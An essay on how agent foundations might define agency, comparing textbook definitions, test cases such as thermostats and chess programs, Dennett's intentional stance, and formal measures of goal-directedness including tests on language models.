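# Definitions of agency: goals, planning, policies and resources as criteria for what counts as an agent

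## The question and the test cases

An agent, in the loosest sense, is something that acts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, the earliest recorded English use of the word is in a 1471 treatise on alchemy, where it meant a force capable of acting on matter. Chemists still use it in roughly that sense. Economists use it for anyone who makes decisions, lawyers for someone who acts on another person's behalf, and AI researchers for the systems they are trying to build. Agent foundations, the study of what agents are and how they can exist inside the world they act on, needs a more exact definition than any of these, but its researchers have not agreed on one.

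A definition of agency serves two purposes here. The first is to determine which systems a theorem about agents applies to. Researchers have proved, for instance, that an agent with suitably consistent preferences behaves as if it were maximising an average score. To apply that result to a bacterium, a company or a piece of software, we need to check whether it counts as an agent, just as we can check whether a group meets the conditions of a theorem about finite groups. The second purpose is to detect agents. A good definition would let us examine a complete physical record of a sealed box, or the billions of numbers that make up a neural network, with nothing labelled, and work out whether there is an agent inside and where it ends and its surroundings begin. Most working definitions are never tested this way, because the people who use them built the agent and already know where it is.

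### A robot with two squares to clean

Four terms recur in nearly every proposal, and a toy example from the chapter *Intelligent Agents* in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook is enough to introduce them. A robot vacuum cleaner stands on one of two squares, A and B, each of which is either clean or dirty. It perceives which square it is on and whether that square is dirty, and it can move left, move right, suck up dirt or do nothing.

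The robot's *environment* is everything outside it that its outputs affect and its inputs come from, which here means the squares and the dirt. Its *policy* is the rule that maps what it has observed so far to an action, or to probabilities over actions. One simple policy is to suck if the current square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square. A policy specifies what to do after every possible history of observations, including histories that never occur. With four possible observations at each step, a run of 1,000 steps has more than 10^602 possible histories, all of which are covered by the simple policy above.

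A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes or histories, with higher numbers for the more preferred ones. Russell and Norvig award one point for each clean square at each step, over a lifetime of 1,000 steps:

$$U = \sum_{t=1}^{1000} c_t$$

where $c_t$ is the number of clean squares after step $t$. Start the robot on A with both squares dirty. It sucks, moves and sucks again, so $c$ runs 1, 1, 2 and stays at 2, for a total of 1,998. No policy can beat that from the same start. But the robot never stops moving. It shuttles between two clean squares until its time runs out, and if the designer deducts a point for every move, its 998 moves bring the score down to 1,000. A robot that halted after cleaning B would keep 1,997.

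To halt at the right moment, though, the robot would have to remember that it left A clean and expect A to stay clean. That takes a *world model*, an internal representation that predicts what would follow from different actions. The simple robot has neither a world model nor the utility function, since its rule depends only on the square underneath it. The designer has both, and the robot still gets a perfect score under the original rules. Much of the difficulty in defining agents comes from this gap between what describes a system well and what the system contains.

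### The textbook definition

The most permissive definition in common use comes from David Poole and Alan Mackworth, who write in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2023) that an agent "is something that acts in an environment". Their examples include worms, dogs, thermostats, airplanes, companies and countries. The section *Agents* in the first edition of their textbook even listed the wind, gravity and a lamp. Russell and Norvig's definition is slightly stricter. They define an agent as anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators (motors, screens, hands).

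The words "can view as" make the definition cover almost anything. Russell and Norvig admit that a pocket calculator fits, as an agent that chooses to display 4 after perceiving the keystrokes for 2 + 2, though they add that this view doesn't help anyone understand calculators. The first version of the chapter, *Intelligent Agents* (Russell and Norvig, 1995), used the example of a clock, an agent that perceives nothing and nearly always does the right thing. A rock also fits if a reader counts being warmed by sunlight as perception and warming the air as action.

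This is not a problem for the textbooks. Russell and Norvig describe the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. Poole and Mackworth do separate "purposive" agents, which prefer some states of the world and act to bring them about, from the rest, which they call "nature". But *Agents Situated in Environments* treats that line as a modelling assumption too: a drug-sniffing dog is purposive for one application and part of nature for another. That is good enough for an engineer who has already decided what to build, but it is no use for the two jobs above. If everything is an agent, a theorem about all agents has to hold for everything, and a search for the unlabelled agent in the box cannot distinguish it from the other contents.

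Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, pointed out that every computer program is an agent if receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting. They therefore required that an agent be part of its environment, that it act over time and in pursuit of its own agenda, and that its actions affect what it senses later. The last condition excludes a payroll program that reads its input, prints its output and stops, because what it prints does not normally affect its later input. It also excludes a spell checker that runs only when someone calls it, though one that monitors a person's typing and corrects it as they go might qualify. Franklin and Graesser conceded that a thermostat qualifies too, and they judged the resulting class too large to be useful as it stood. They hoped to narrow it the way topologists narrow a broad class of spaces,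 by adding properties until they reach a subclass about which they can prove things. That seems the right aim, but the properties are difficult to find.

### Intentions, and products

Philosophers have mostly started with people. Donald Davidson developed an account from 1963 on that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* treats as the basis of the standard theory. On this account, an event is an action if it is intentional under some description. If someone turns on a light and unintentionally alerts a burglar, the two are one event, so alerting the burglar is also something the person did. An event is intentional if a desire and a belief (or, in later versions, an intention) make sense of it from the agent's point of view and cause it in the right way. It is hard to specify what counts as the right way. In Davidson's own example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of another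 man on the rope, and the thought is so unnerving that the climber's grip loosens. This is not an action, even though the right mental state caused the right movement.

This account is much narrower than the textbook definitions. Davidson thought that beliefs and desires require language, so only humans would count as agents. Some philosophers reply that the theory covers one important kind of agency and leaves room for simpler ones; Barandiaran and colleagues, for example, count bacteria as minimal agents. Others revise the theory's account of the mind, as Michael Bratman did by arguing that plans can't be reduced to beliefs and desires. However, the theory does little to help detect agents, because finding out whether anything in the sealed box has beliefs is no easier than finding out whether the box contains an agent.

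Most people in 2026 encounter the word "agent" on a product page. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* describes big retailers embracing software that buys things for customers. Caimito's *What an AI Agent Actually Is* (2026), written for a business readership, explains that such a product is a model inside a software loop, with tools, permissions, memory and a condition for stopping. Companies define the term differently. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, quotes two definitions from 2024. The AI company Anthropic requires the language model to direct its own process and use of tools, while LangChain, which makes software for building such products, requires only that the model decide the control flow of an application. Both are reasonable ways to describe a design, but they don't help classify dogs,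 missiles or firms, and the label on a shopping program doesn't settle whether it is an agent in the sense that matters to a theorem.

### Nine systems

A few simple systems test a definition of agency better than abstract argument does. Several are familiar from the literature. The wiki page *Comparison of terms related to agency* lists about twenty cases, including a bottle cap, a thermostat, a plant, a rocket's targeting system and a tree-searching chess program, alongside more than a dozen criteria for sorting them.

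A *rock* stays where it is until something moves it. It is the control case, because a definition of agency that covers a rock probably covers everything.

A *bottle cap* is a harder case because it has a function. It holds in water that would otherwise spill when the bottle is shaken, tipped over or carried, and somebody designed it to do this. But the cap senses nothing and never changes what it does, so it tests whether a definition can distinguish having a function from pursuing a goal.

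A *ball in a valley* rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, and it rolls back if someone pushes it partway up. Gravity and friction fully explain this behavior, though it can look like persistence. A small ridge on the way down may trap the ball permanently.

The *thermostat* adds a sensor and a switch. It turns the heater on below 20 degrees and off above 20, which keeps the room near 20 even on cold nights or when windows are open. Poole and Mackworth say that preferences are embedded in the thermostat, though they grant that it arguably does not know them. If the same switch were connected to an air conditioner, it would still turn on when the room was cold, making the room colder.

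A *tree* grows toward light, sends roots toward water and puts out new shoots after pruning. It has no nervous system, and nobody designed it. It does far more than the thermostat, but so slowly that people tend not to notice.

A *guided missile* follows an evasive target. Many missiles turn in proportion to how fast the line of sight to the target is rotating, and this simple rule lets them intercept the target without calculating where they will meet it. People readily say that the missile is "trying" to hit the aircraft, although a person chose the aircraft as the target.

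The *chess program* is the only one of the nine designed to compare options. It takes each legal move, works through the opponent's replies and its own replies to those, scores the positions at the end of each line and plays the move that leads to the best result it can force. It has a world model (the rules of chess) and something like a utility function (the scores). Its model covers only the game, so it will do nothing to stop someone from unplugging it.

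Another test case is the *trained network whose weights are frozen*. During training, an algorithm adjusted millions or billions of numerical weights until the network did well at some task. The weights no longer change, so the network is now a fixed rule from inputs to outputs. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, observe that people do not usually count a network that recognises handwritten digits as an agent, since it takes no action beyond sorting its inputs. People hesitate over whether a network that plays a video game is an agent, although it is also a fixed rule from inputs to outputs. If it has anything like a goal, the goal came from training, and nobody wrote it down.

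The *firm*, finally, is made of agents. It sets targets, responds to prices and can outlive everyone who works for it. Poole and Mackworth count companies as agents without comment and suggest that they can be more intelligent than individual people. But it is unclear whether contractors or shareholders are part of a firm, and philosophers disagree about whether it makes sense to say that a group has beliefs of its own.

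### Three choices

Much of the disagreement over these cases comes from three choices that the author of a definition has to make, knowingly or not.

Definitions of agency differ on whether a system's internal workings matter. Russell and Norvig's 1995 chapter considers the square-root key on a calculator. One calculator could store a table of answers. Another could run Newton's method, which starts from a guess $z$ and keeps replacing it with $z - (z^2 - x)/(2z)$ until $z^2$ is close enough to $x$. Someone pressing the keys could not tell them apart. In principle, a table could also replace a chess program, though they estimate that it would need about 35^100 entries. A purely behavioural definition has to classify the chess program and the table the same way. Poole and Mackworth accept this and judge an agent solely by how it acts. The philosopher Daniel Dennett does too, in a different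 spirit, since he holds that it is right to ascribe beliefs and desires to a system when doing so predicts its behaviour well. Such a definition can be applied to a firm or a bacterium without first settling how it works. But it misses a practical difference between the two chess systems. If one rule of chess changes, a programmer can fix the searching program with a small edit, while the table becomes useless. A structural definition, which requires a search or a world model inside the system, captures that difference, but anyone applying it has to say what counts as a search in a network of neurons or numerical weights.

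Authors also have to decide whether to count only what a system does or also what it would do in other circumstances. The female sphex wasp, another of Russell and Norvig's examples, drags a caterpillar to her burrow, goes in to check that all is well, then comes out and drags the caterpillar inside. Anyone watching one such trip would take her for a careful planner. But if an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches while she is in the burrow, she drags it back and checks the burrow again, and she will repeat this dozens of times. She follows the same policy throughout, but an uninterrupted trip doesn't show how she responds when the caterpillar is moved. A definition based on what a system does can be applied from a recording alone. One based on what it would do requires experiments, or a model good enough to replace them, but seems much closer to what people mean by pursuing a goal.

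The remaining choice is whether to define agency by a yes-or-no test or as a matter of degree. A yes-or-no test suits theorems, but Franklin and Graesser doubted that any concept outside mathematics has sharp edges, and they expected their own definition to fail in borderline cases. Chai and Railton instead list seven capacities that a system can have to different degrees (representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy), and they decline to rank the resulting profiles on one scale. A sponge larva that swims toward light and finds a place to anchor scores low on these capacities, as does a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room. A grain of sand that drifts along the larva's path has none of them. Such profiles probably describe these cases better than a sharp line would, but they make theorems harder to apply. A result can hold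 approximately for systems that are approximately ideal, provided somebody can measure how far from ideal they are, and seven separate scores do not provide that single measure.

Bent proposes both a threshold for agency and a spectrum above it. To meet the threshold, a system must have a lasting and measurable effect on its environment, pursue goals through planning in several steps, and keep track of the state of its environment from one interaction to the next. The thermostat is excluded because it doesn't plan. The sponge larva, which Chai and Railton count as an agent, is also excluded.

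## Agents as systems best predicted by goals

Several formal definitions of agency start from Dennett's account of belief and desire, which is about how people predict what a system will do. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies. Someone taking the *physical stance* uses a thing's materials, the forces acting on it and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Someone taking the *design stance* ignores those details and expects the thing to work as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery, though the prediction fails if someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium. Someone taking the *intentional stance* treats the system as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe, given where it is and what it has encountered, and what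 it ought to want, and then expect it to act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

Dennett introduced the term *intentional system* in *Intentional Systems* (1971) for anything whose behaviour people can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it. By 1981 he was making the stronger claim that a system really has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour, and that there is nothing more to having them.

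Any object can be described as having beliefs and desires, but the description doesn't always help us predict what the object will do. Dennett's example is a lectern, which might believe that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and want above all to stay there. The intentional stance correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but we already knew that and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. The same is true of a rock. Assuming that a chess program wants to win does help us predict its moves, because a typical position allows many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen reasonable ones, and the assumption rules out most of the others.

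The thermostat is a borderline case of a system best predicted by goals. Dennett grants it about half a dozen beliefs (that the room is too cold, that the boiler is on) and fewer desires, but an engineer who understands the switch can predict it without them. It is also unclear what the beliefs would be about, because the same mechanism, connected to a different sensor and a valve, would regulate the water in a tank. If someone gave the thermostat an eye that can spot shivering people, some facts about winters in Winnipeg, and the job of buying its own fuel, each addition would leave fewer other jobs the device could do, until in practice only one interpretation fit. Dennett places the thermostat and a human being at opposite ends of one scale, with no point between them at which real belief begins.

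Dennett argues that anyone is free to take the intentional stance or leave it, but how well it works is an objective fact. Robert Nozick objected that if the stance is only a convenience for people who can't do the physics, agency might depend on the observer. His example was Martians who can predict Wall Street particle by particle, and to whom we are as simple as thermostats are to engineers. Dennett answers that these Martians would miss a real pattern, because a stockbroker could order 500 shares of General Motors with any of countless finger movements and vocal vibrations, and the market would respond in the same way to all of them.

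### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this into a calculation. They assume an observer already knows which part of the world is the system and what its inputs and outputs are, although that choice can affect the answer. The observer then compares two ways to explain the outputs $y$ given the inputs $x$.

A *device* is a system that the observer describes directly by its input-output rule. Since the observer doesn't know which rule is at work, the calculation averages over all the rules $d$ under consideration, each with a prior weight $w_d$:

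$$M_d(y \mid x) = \sum_d w_d \, d(y \mid x)$$

An *agent* is a system that the observer describes by a goal. For each utility function $u$, the observer uses a model of the environment to work out which actions would lead to the most utility. The policy $\pi_u$ takes one of these best actions most of the time and errs with some probability $\varepsilon$, which is also unknown, so the calculation averages over its possible values. Averaging over goals then gives

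$$M_g(y \mid x) = \sum_u w_u \, \pi_u(y \mid x)$$

If the observer starts out thinking that the two kinds of description are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_g(y \mid x) + M_d(y \mid x)}$$

The better explanation is the one that assigned the observed behaviour a higher probability in advance. Suppose there are four possible goals and four possible moves at each step, with a single best move toward each goal, and a system makes the best move toward one of the goals 20 times in a row. That goal has a prior weight of 1/4, and averaging $(1-\varepsilon)^{20}$ over all error rates $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1 gives 1/21, so the agent mixture assigns this behaviour a probability of at least 1/84. Under random guessing, the probability would be about one in a trillion.

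Orseau and colleagues tried this in a small gridworld, where a triangle moves up, down, left or right among walls and four coloured balloons, which are the possible goals. A device reacts only to what is in the cell ahead (a wall, nothing or one of the balloons) and to its own last move, which makes 24 possible contexts. The first time a context occurs, the device mixture gives each move a probability of 1/4. If the system repeats the same move in that context, the move's probability rises to 2/5, then 3/6, and so on, so the mixture soon predicts simple repeated behaviour well.

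The results are negative log likelihoods, $-\ln M$, and lower numbers mean better predictions.

| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent |
| Takes a roundabout route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent |
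| Changes goal midway, if agents may switch goals | 64.49 | 30.30 | agent |
| Changes goal midway, if they may not | 64.49 | 92.14 | device |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | device |

Raising $e$ to the power of a difference turns it into odds. For the straight run to the magenta balloon, 18.16 − 11.31 = 6.85, and $e^{6.85}$ is about 944. The behaviour was 944 times as probable under the agent mixture, so an observer who began with even odds should now be 99.9% sure that the system is an agent, and one who began 1% sure should now be about 90% sure. For the circling triangle, the odds in favour of a device are more than 250 million to one.

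A system can make mistakes and still count as an agent under this definition. The roundabout route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, yet the odds that it came from an agent are about 98,000 to one, far higher than for the straight run. The blue balloon is hard to reach, and the long trajectory provides more evidence of agency despite the mistakes.

In one of the other two cases, a triangle heads for the magenta balloon and then goes to the green one instead. The calculation classifies it as a device unless the observer allows for agents that change their minds. The triangle's behaviour is the same either way, so the verdict depends on which goals the observer includes. In the other case, the triangle moves at random. The calculation compares only agents and devices, and it gives this triangle a 92% probability of being a device. Neither description suits it, since giving all four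 moves equal probability would score 100 ln 4, or 138.6, which is better than both.

In the general version of the theory, every computable rule counts as a possible device, with a weight that halves for each extra bit in its description. Some of those rules consist of a planner plus a goal, so an observer can redescribe any agent as a device by adding the fixed number of bits needed to specify the planner. The evidence for an agent can therefore never grow beyond a fixed limit. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalizing devices for computing time, since planning is slow. But agents receive no penalty for planning, so nearly everything may now look like an agent. To compensate, they propose doubling the penalty for the length of an agent's goal. This may restore the balance, but it also shows how much the answer depends on whether agents or devices are penalized for planning.

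The theory classifies familiar cases sensibly. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, which a goal of reaching the ground would not. The thermostat is a borderline case because "heat when the room is below the set temperature" is about as short as "keep the room near the set temperature". The Go program AlphaGo includes a trained network that proposes moves and can play well without search. Describing this network mechanically takes a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, while the goal of winning at Go takes one line. By this definition, a trained network with frozen weights can clearly be an agent, even if it only reacts.

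### Scoring against chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), which compares predictions based on goals with pure chance instead of with devices. In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves left or right. Its utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

To compute MEG, take each level of expected utility that some policy could achieve, and find the most random policy that achieves it. This yields a range of models of the mouse, from hopeless to perfect, that assume nothing about it except how well it does. With only one decision to make, these policies have the form

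$$\pi'(d \mid s) \propto e^{\beta \, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]}$$

where $s$ is what the mouse sees, $d$ is its move, and $\beta$ measures how rational it is. At $\beta = 0$ it moves at random, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches the optimal policy. MEG is the predictive accuracy of the best of these models, minus the accuracy of a random guess:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \, \mathbb{E}_\pi \left[ \sum_D \left( \log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|} \right) \right]$$

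Here $D$ runs over the decisions, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information available at each one, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options.

Suppose the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The best model has $\beta = \ln 2$ and also assigns that choice a probability of 0.8. Its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.69 for a coin flip, so MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, and the score is zero for any utility that the system can't affect.

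A thermostat that always makes the uniquely best choice between on and off has a MEG score of 0.69 per decision, the same as the perfect mouse. Orseau and colleagues treated the thermostat as a borderline case because a simple rule predicts its behaviour as well as a goal does. MEG doesn't compare the goal with a simple rule, so it measures how far behaviour is from chance but not whether a goal explains the behaviour better than a mechanism would.

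The utility function is often unknown. In that case, MacDermott and colleagues choose a class of utility functions, such as all functions of some target variable, and take the highest MEG in the class. If utility can depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some utility function in the class rewards exactly the actions it takes. For this reason they see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it outputs. A target that leaves out what the system is pursuing can make the score misleadingly low. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy's measure penalises complicated utility functions, which is another way to exclude those tailored to a system's behaviour.

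One test of MEG used CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a goal in one corner, a cliff along the top and a wind that sometimes blows the agent toward the edge. MEG fell toward zero as more random moves were added to a good policy. Measured for the environment's actual reward, it was only 2.4 when 10% of moves were random and 0.2 when half were. The drop is steep because a few falls lower the expected utility so much that a fairly random policy can do equally badly.

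A second experiment made the task easier by widening the goal from one square to four. Measured against the actual reward, an optimal policy scored 37.8 with one goal square, then 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9 with two, three and four. When many policies do well, doing well is weaker evidence of a goal, though the small rise at the end doesn't fit this pattern. When a neural network searched for the best-fitting utility function, the scores stayed between 32 and 35. The policies always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the one actually rewarded described them better. The search guarantees only a lower bound on the best possible score, and it seems to have missed the best-fitting function in the one-square case, where it found 34.3 although the actual reward gave 37.8.

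### Tests on language models

A system can have a goal and be bad at achieving it, and both measures so far tend to confuse this with having no goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they measure it as

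$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{capable}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

where $R_\pi$ is how well the model actually does, $R_{\text{random}}$ is how well random actions would do, and $R_{\text{capable}}$ is how well the model would do if it made full use of its abilities. If random towers average 15 cm, the model could build 18 cm and it builds 17 cm, then GD is 2/3. A weak model that does its best gets a score of 1.

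To estimate $R_{\text{capable}}$, the researchers split a task into parts and tested each part alone. In one task, the model was given three to five blocks and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error of around 10%. The researchers first asked the model only to estimate the height of a block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated the towers that a model with those errors would build, and compared them with the towers the model actually built. In other tasks, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with random slips and distracting Wikipedia excerpts.

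They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and most fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and went ahead without them. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified tower but did no better than other models when it also had to plan the tower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full capabilities. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model and not only about the task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but did not make it fully goal-directed.

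A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model lacks goals. Developers may have trained these models to give short answers and finish quickly, which competes with measuring carefully. People also balance doing a task well against saving energy. The test measures how strongly a model pursues the goal in its prompt and can miss other goals. It also doesn't help much in deciding what counts as an agent, since a thermostat that uses its one capability at every opportunity would score 1. These models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, so their individual scores are mainly of historical interest.

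Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B the full layout of mazes that varied in size and number of walls, and compared its moves with the best possible ones. The model made more mistakes in larger and more cluttered mazes, but rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. One would expect this if the goal, rather than some quirk of the layout, was guiding its moves.

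In the experiment with keys, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time a locked door blocked the way. When the researchers removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were toward the key. In another maze, with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it collected the key 67% of the time and reached the goal 71% of the time, compared with 76% without the key. Assuming that the model aims only to reach the goal predicts most of what it does, but assuming that it also values keys probably predicts its behavior a little better.

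### Too many goals fit

McGregor, Virgo and colleagues (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, asked which systems can be described in terms of goals and beliefs. Virgo and Biehl had earlier studied when one can interpret a machine's internal states as beliefs about hidden features of its environment. The 2024 paper uses only outward behaviour, described by a rule that gives the probability of each output after any history. It pairs this rule with an imagined environment, which represents what the system believes, and a condition for success, which represents what it wants. The description fits if no other rule would succeed more often in that environment.

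Every system has at least one description like this, because a trivial goal succeeds whatever the system does. A stricter test requires the system's behaviour to be the only best option given the beliefs and the goal. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) proves that exactly the deterministic systems pass this test. For any deterministic system, an environment can supply random inputs and count any departure from the system's rule as a failure, so that only that rule always succeeds. A system that randomises is equivalent to one that draws a deterministic rule by lottery at the start. If the lottery does as well as anything can, then so does each rule it might draw, and the randomising system is not the only best option. A pocket calculator is deterministic, so it passes even the stricter test. Optimality for some goal therefore can't be what makes a system an agent, unless there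 is a limit on which goals count.

A related problem arises when the system is not fully rational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function plus a *planner*, which turns any reward function into a policy. An observer sees only the resulting policy, and many pairs of planner and reward function produce the same one. For example, a strong chess player's moves could come from someone who wants to win and plans well, someone who wants to lose but always picks the worst move for that goal, or someone who wants nothing and whose planner produces these moves whatever the reward function.

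Armstrong and Mindermann proved that choosing the simplest pair of planner and reward doesn't identify the true pair. Any pair determines the policy, so its description can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. But anyone who has the policy can build an absurd pair with a small, fixed amount of extra description, for example a planner that ignores its reward and outputs the policy. The absurd pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair can be. The true one is probably more complicated, because it also has to specify which of a person's choices are mistakes. An observer needs some prior assumption about what counts as a mistake, because this can't be learned from behaviour alone, however much is observed.

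This is less damaging to the definition of agency than it sounds, because someone who wants to know whether a system is an agent only needs to know that some reasonable goal predicts it well, not which goal it has. MEG, for example, gives the same score for a utility function and its opposite, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese is exactly as goal-directed as one that always gets it. Researchers still have to exclude the absurd pairs, and they do this by restricting the goals (to four balloons, say, or to functions of the state). Experiments can help too. Arghal and colleagues cite a result that an experimenter who can design the environments can in principle identify an agent's goal. However, the result assumes that the agent maximises its utility perfectly, which removes the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised.

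Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their counterexamples to MEG are weak. In one, a mouse wanders through a grid with no cheese, so wandering is as good a way to get cheese as any other. In another, the mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. In each case, every policy earns the same utility, so the only model left in the calculation is the random one and MEG is zero, which seems right.

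Rajcic and Søgaard's question about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse in a simple maze might want this piece of cheese, any cheese or an end to its hunger, and all three goals predict the same moves. MacDermott and colleagues add to the difficulty by proving that a system that can affect its target only through an intermediate variable looks at least as goal-directed toward that variable as toward the target. A mouse may therefore seem to want the square at least as much as the cheese on it. Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that MEG models one agent at a time. When two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation soon becomes intractable. This would be a serious obstacle to measuring the goal-directedness of a firm in a market.

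Dennett anticipated part of this. He argued that when two interpretations of a person fit equally well, there is no fact about which is correct, but it is still an objective fact that both fit. This is a good defence of the claim that goal-directed patterns are real, but it is less helpful to someone who has to choose a single set of goals before computing a score.

### The rock in the pipe

The calculation by Orseau and colleagues considers only what a system actually does, so it may mistake an accident for a goal. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues against it with the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, and so reduces the flow of water as well as any rock could.

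How serious this problem is depends on how we describe the rock. If staying put is its only possible output, both mixtures predict it with certainty, and the odds don't change. If we treat its size as a choice among ten possible sizes, only one of which blocks the pipe, then its MEG is ln 10, or about 2.3, the highest possible score. Rejecting the second description because a rock's size isn't a decision would assume we already know what an agent is. A better reply is that a rock can fit a pipe by luck, but a triangle is very unlikely to follow the shortest path to a balloon through dozens of junctions by luck. This reply doesn't cover systems that something else has selected. A rock that a plumber picked from a beach because it fits the pipe doesn't fit by accident, but it still isn't trying to do anything.

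Kenton and colleagues also observed that when a system has very few possible behaviours, describing it by a goal is no shorter than describing the behaviours directly. The gridworld formulas give the same result. If a mouse chooses once between left and right, the device mixture and the agent mixture, averaged over all error rates, both give each move a probability of 1/2, so the odds stay even whatever the mouse does. They are still even if the cheese is always on the left and the mouse goes left a thousand times. The odds shift only when the cheese moves. After ten correct moves in each direction, the observed moves have a probability of 1/121 under a device that treats the two situations separately and 1/21 under an agent whose goal is cheese, which gives odds of almost 6 to 1 for the agent.

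It makes sense that the cheese has to move, because only then can an observer see the behaviour follow the goal. In their remedy, Kenton and colleagues go further and ask whether a system would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The rock would not change its policy if the pipe were wider. MacDermott and colleagues accept that their score holds only for the circumstances in which it is measured, and suggest that testing a system under such changes might separate its true goals from spurious ones.

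### Why the stance works

Even where the intentional stance predicts a system well, it may not explain why those predictions work. Dennett's easy answer is that an engineer designed the thermostat to behave sensibly, and evolution designed people to believe and want roughly what they should. The hard answer would describe the machinery. Anyone can look up how a thermostat works, but for people Dennett could only say in 1981 that "we just do not know". He guessed that the brain uses something like an internal language, since no other known system of representation is as compact and as easy to extend. But the pattern in behaviour would be real even if that guess were wrong.

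In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett suggests that a goal adds something to a mechanical explanation when it unifies behaviours that no single mechanism unifies. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many signals, and probably no single chemical or physiological account covers all of those behaviours and nothing else. In each case, though, the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. A thermostat closes its switch by the same mechanism each time, so the mechanism already unifies everything that a desire for warmth would explain. This *unity condition* gives a principled reason to exclude the thermostat, whereas comparing the lengths of the goal-based and mechanical descriptions gives a near tie. However, applying the condition requires some knowledge of the mechanism.

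Arghal and colleagues trained small classifiers to read information from the internal activations of their maze-running model. They could recover a coarse map of the maze, with the approximate positions of the model and the goal, as well as plans several moves long. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. After the model reasoned in words about what to do, its activations contained less information about the layout of the maze and more about the next move.

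## Agents as physical processes that reach a target

Before Dennett wrote about stances, the founders of cybernetics defined purpose by how a system works. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), by Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow, argued that purposeful behaviour requires *negative feedback*, in which signals from the goal correct the system's errors. A torpedo that homes in on a ship meets this criterion, as does the thermostat. A clock doesn't, although someone designed it for a purpose. Nor does the ball in the valley, because it receives no signal from the bottom. Most later definitions still include a target but don't require a signal from it. They depend on how unlikely the system was to hit its target by chance, or how reliably it gets there from different starting points.

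### Optimisation power

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, scores an outcome by how small a target the system hit. Rank all the possible outcomes by preference, find what share of them are at least as good as the outcome $x$ that actually happened, and take the negative logarithm:

$$\mathrm{OP}(x) = -\log_2 P(\text{an outcome at least as good as } x)$$

The answer is in bits, and each extra bit means that the target was half the size.

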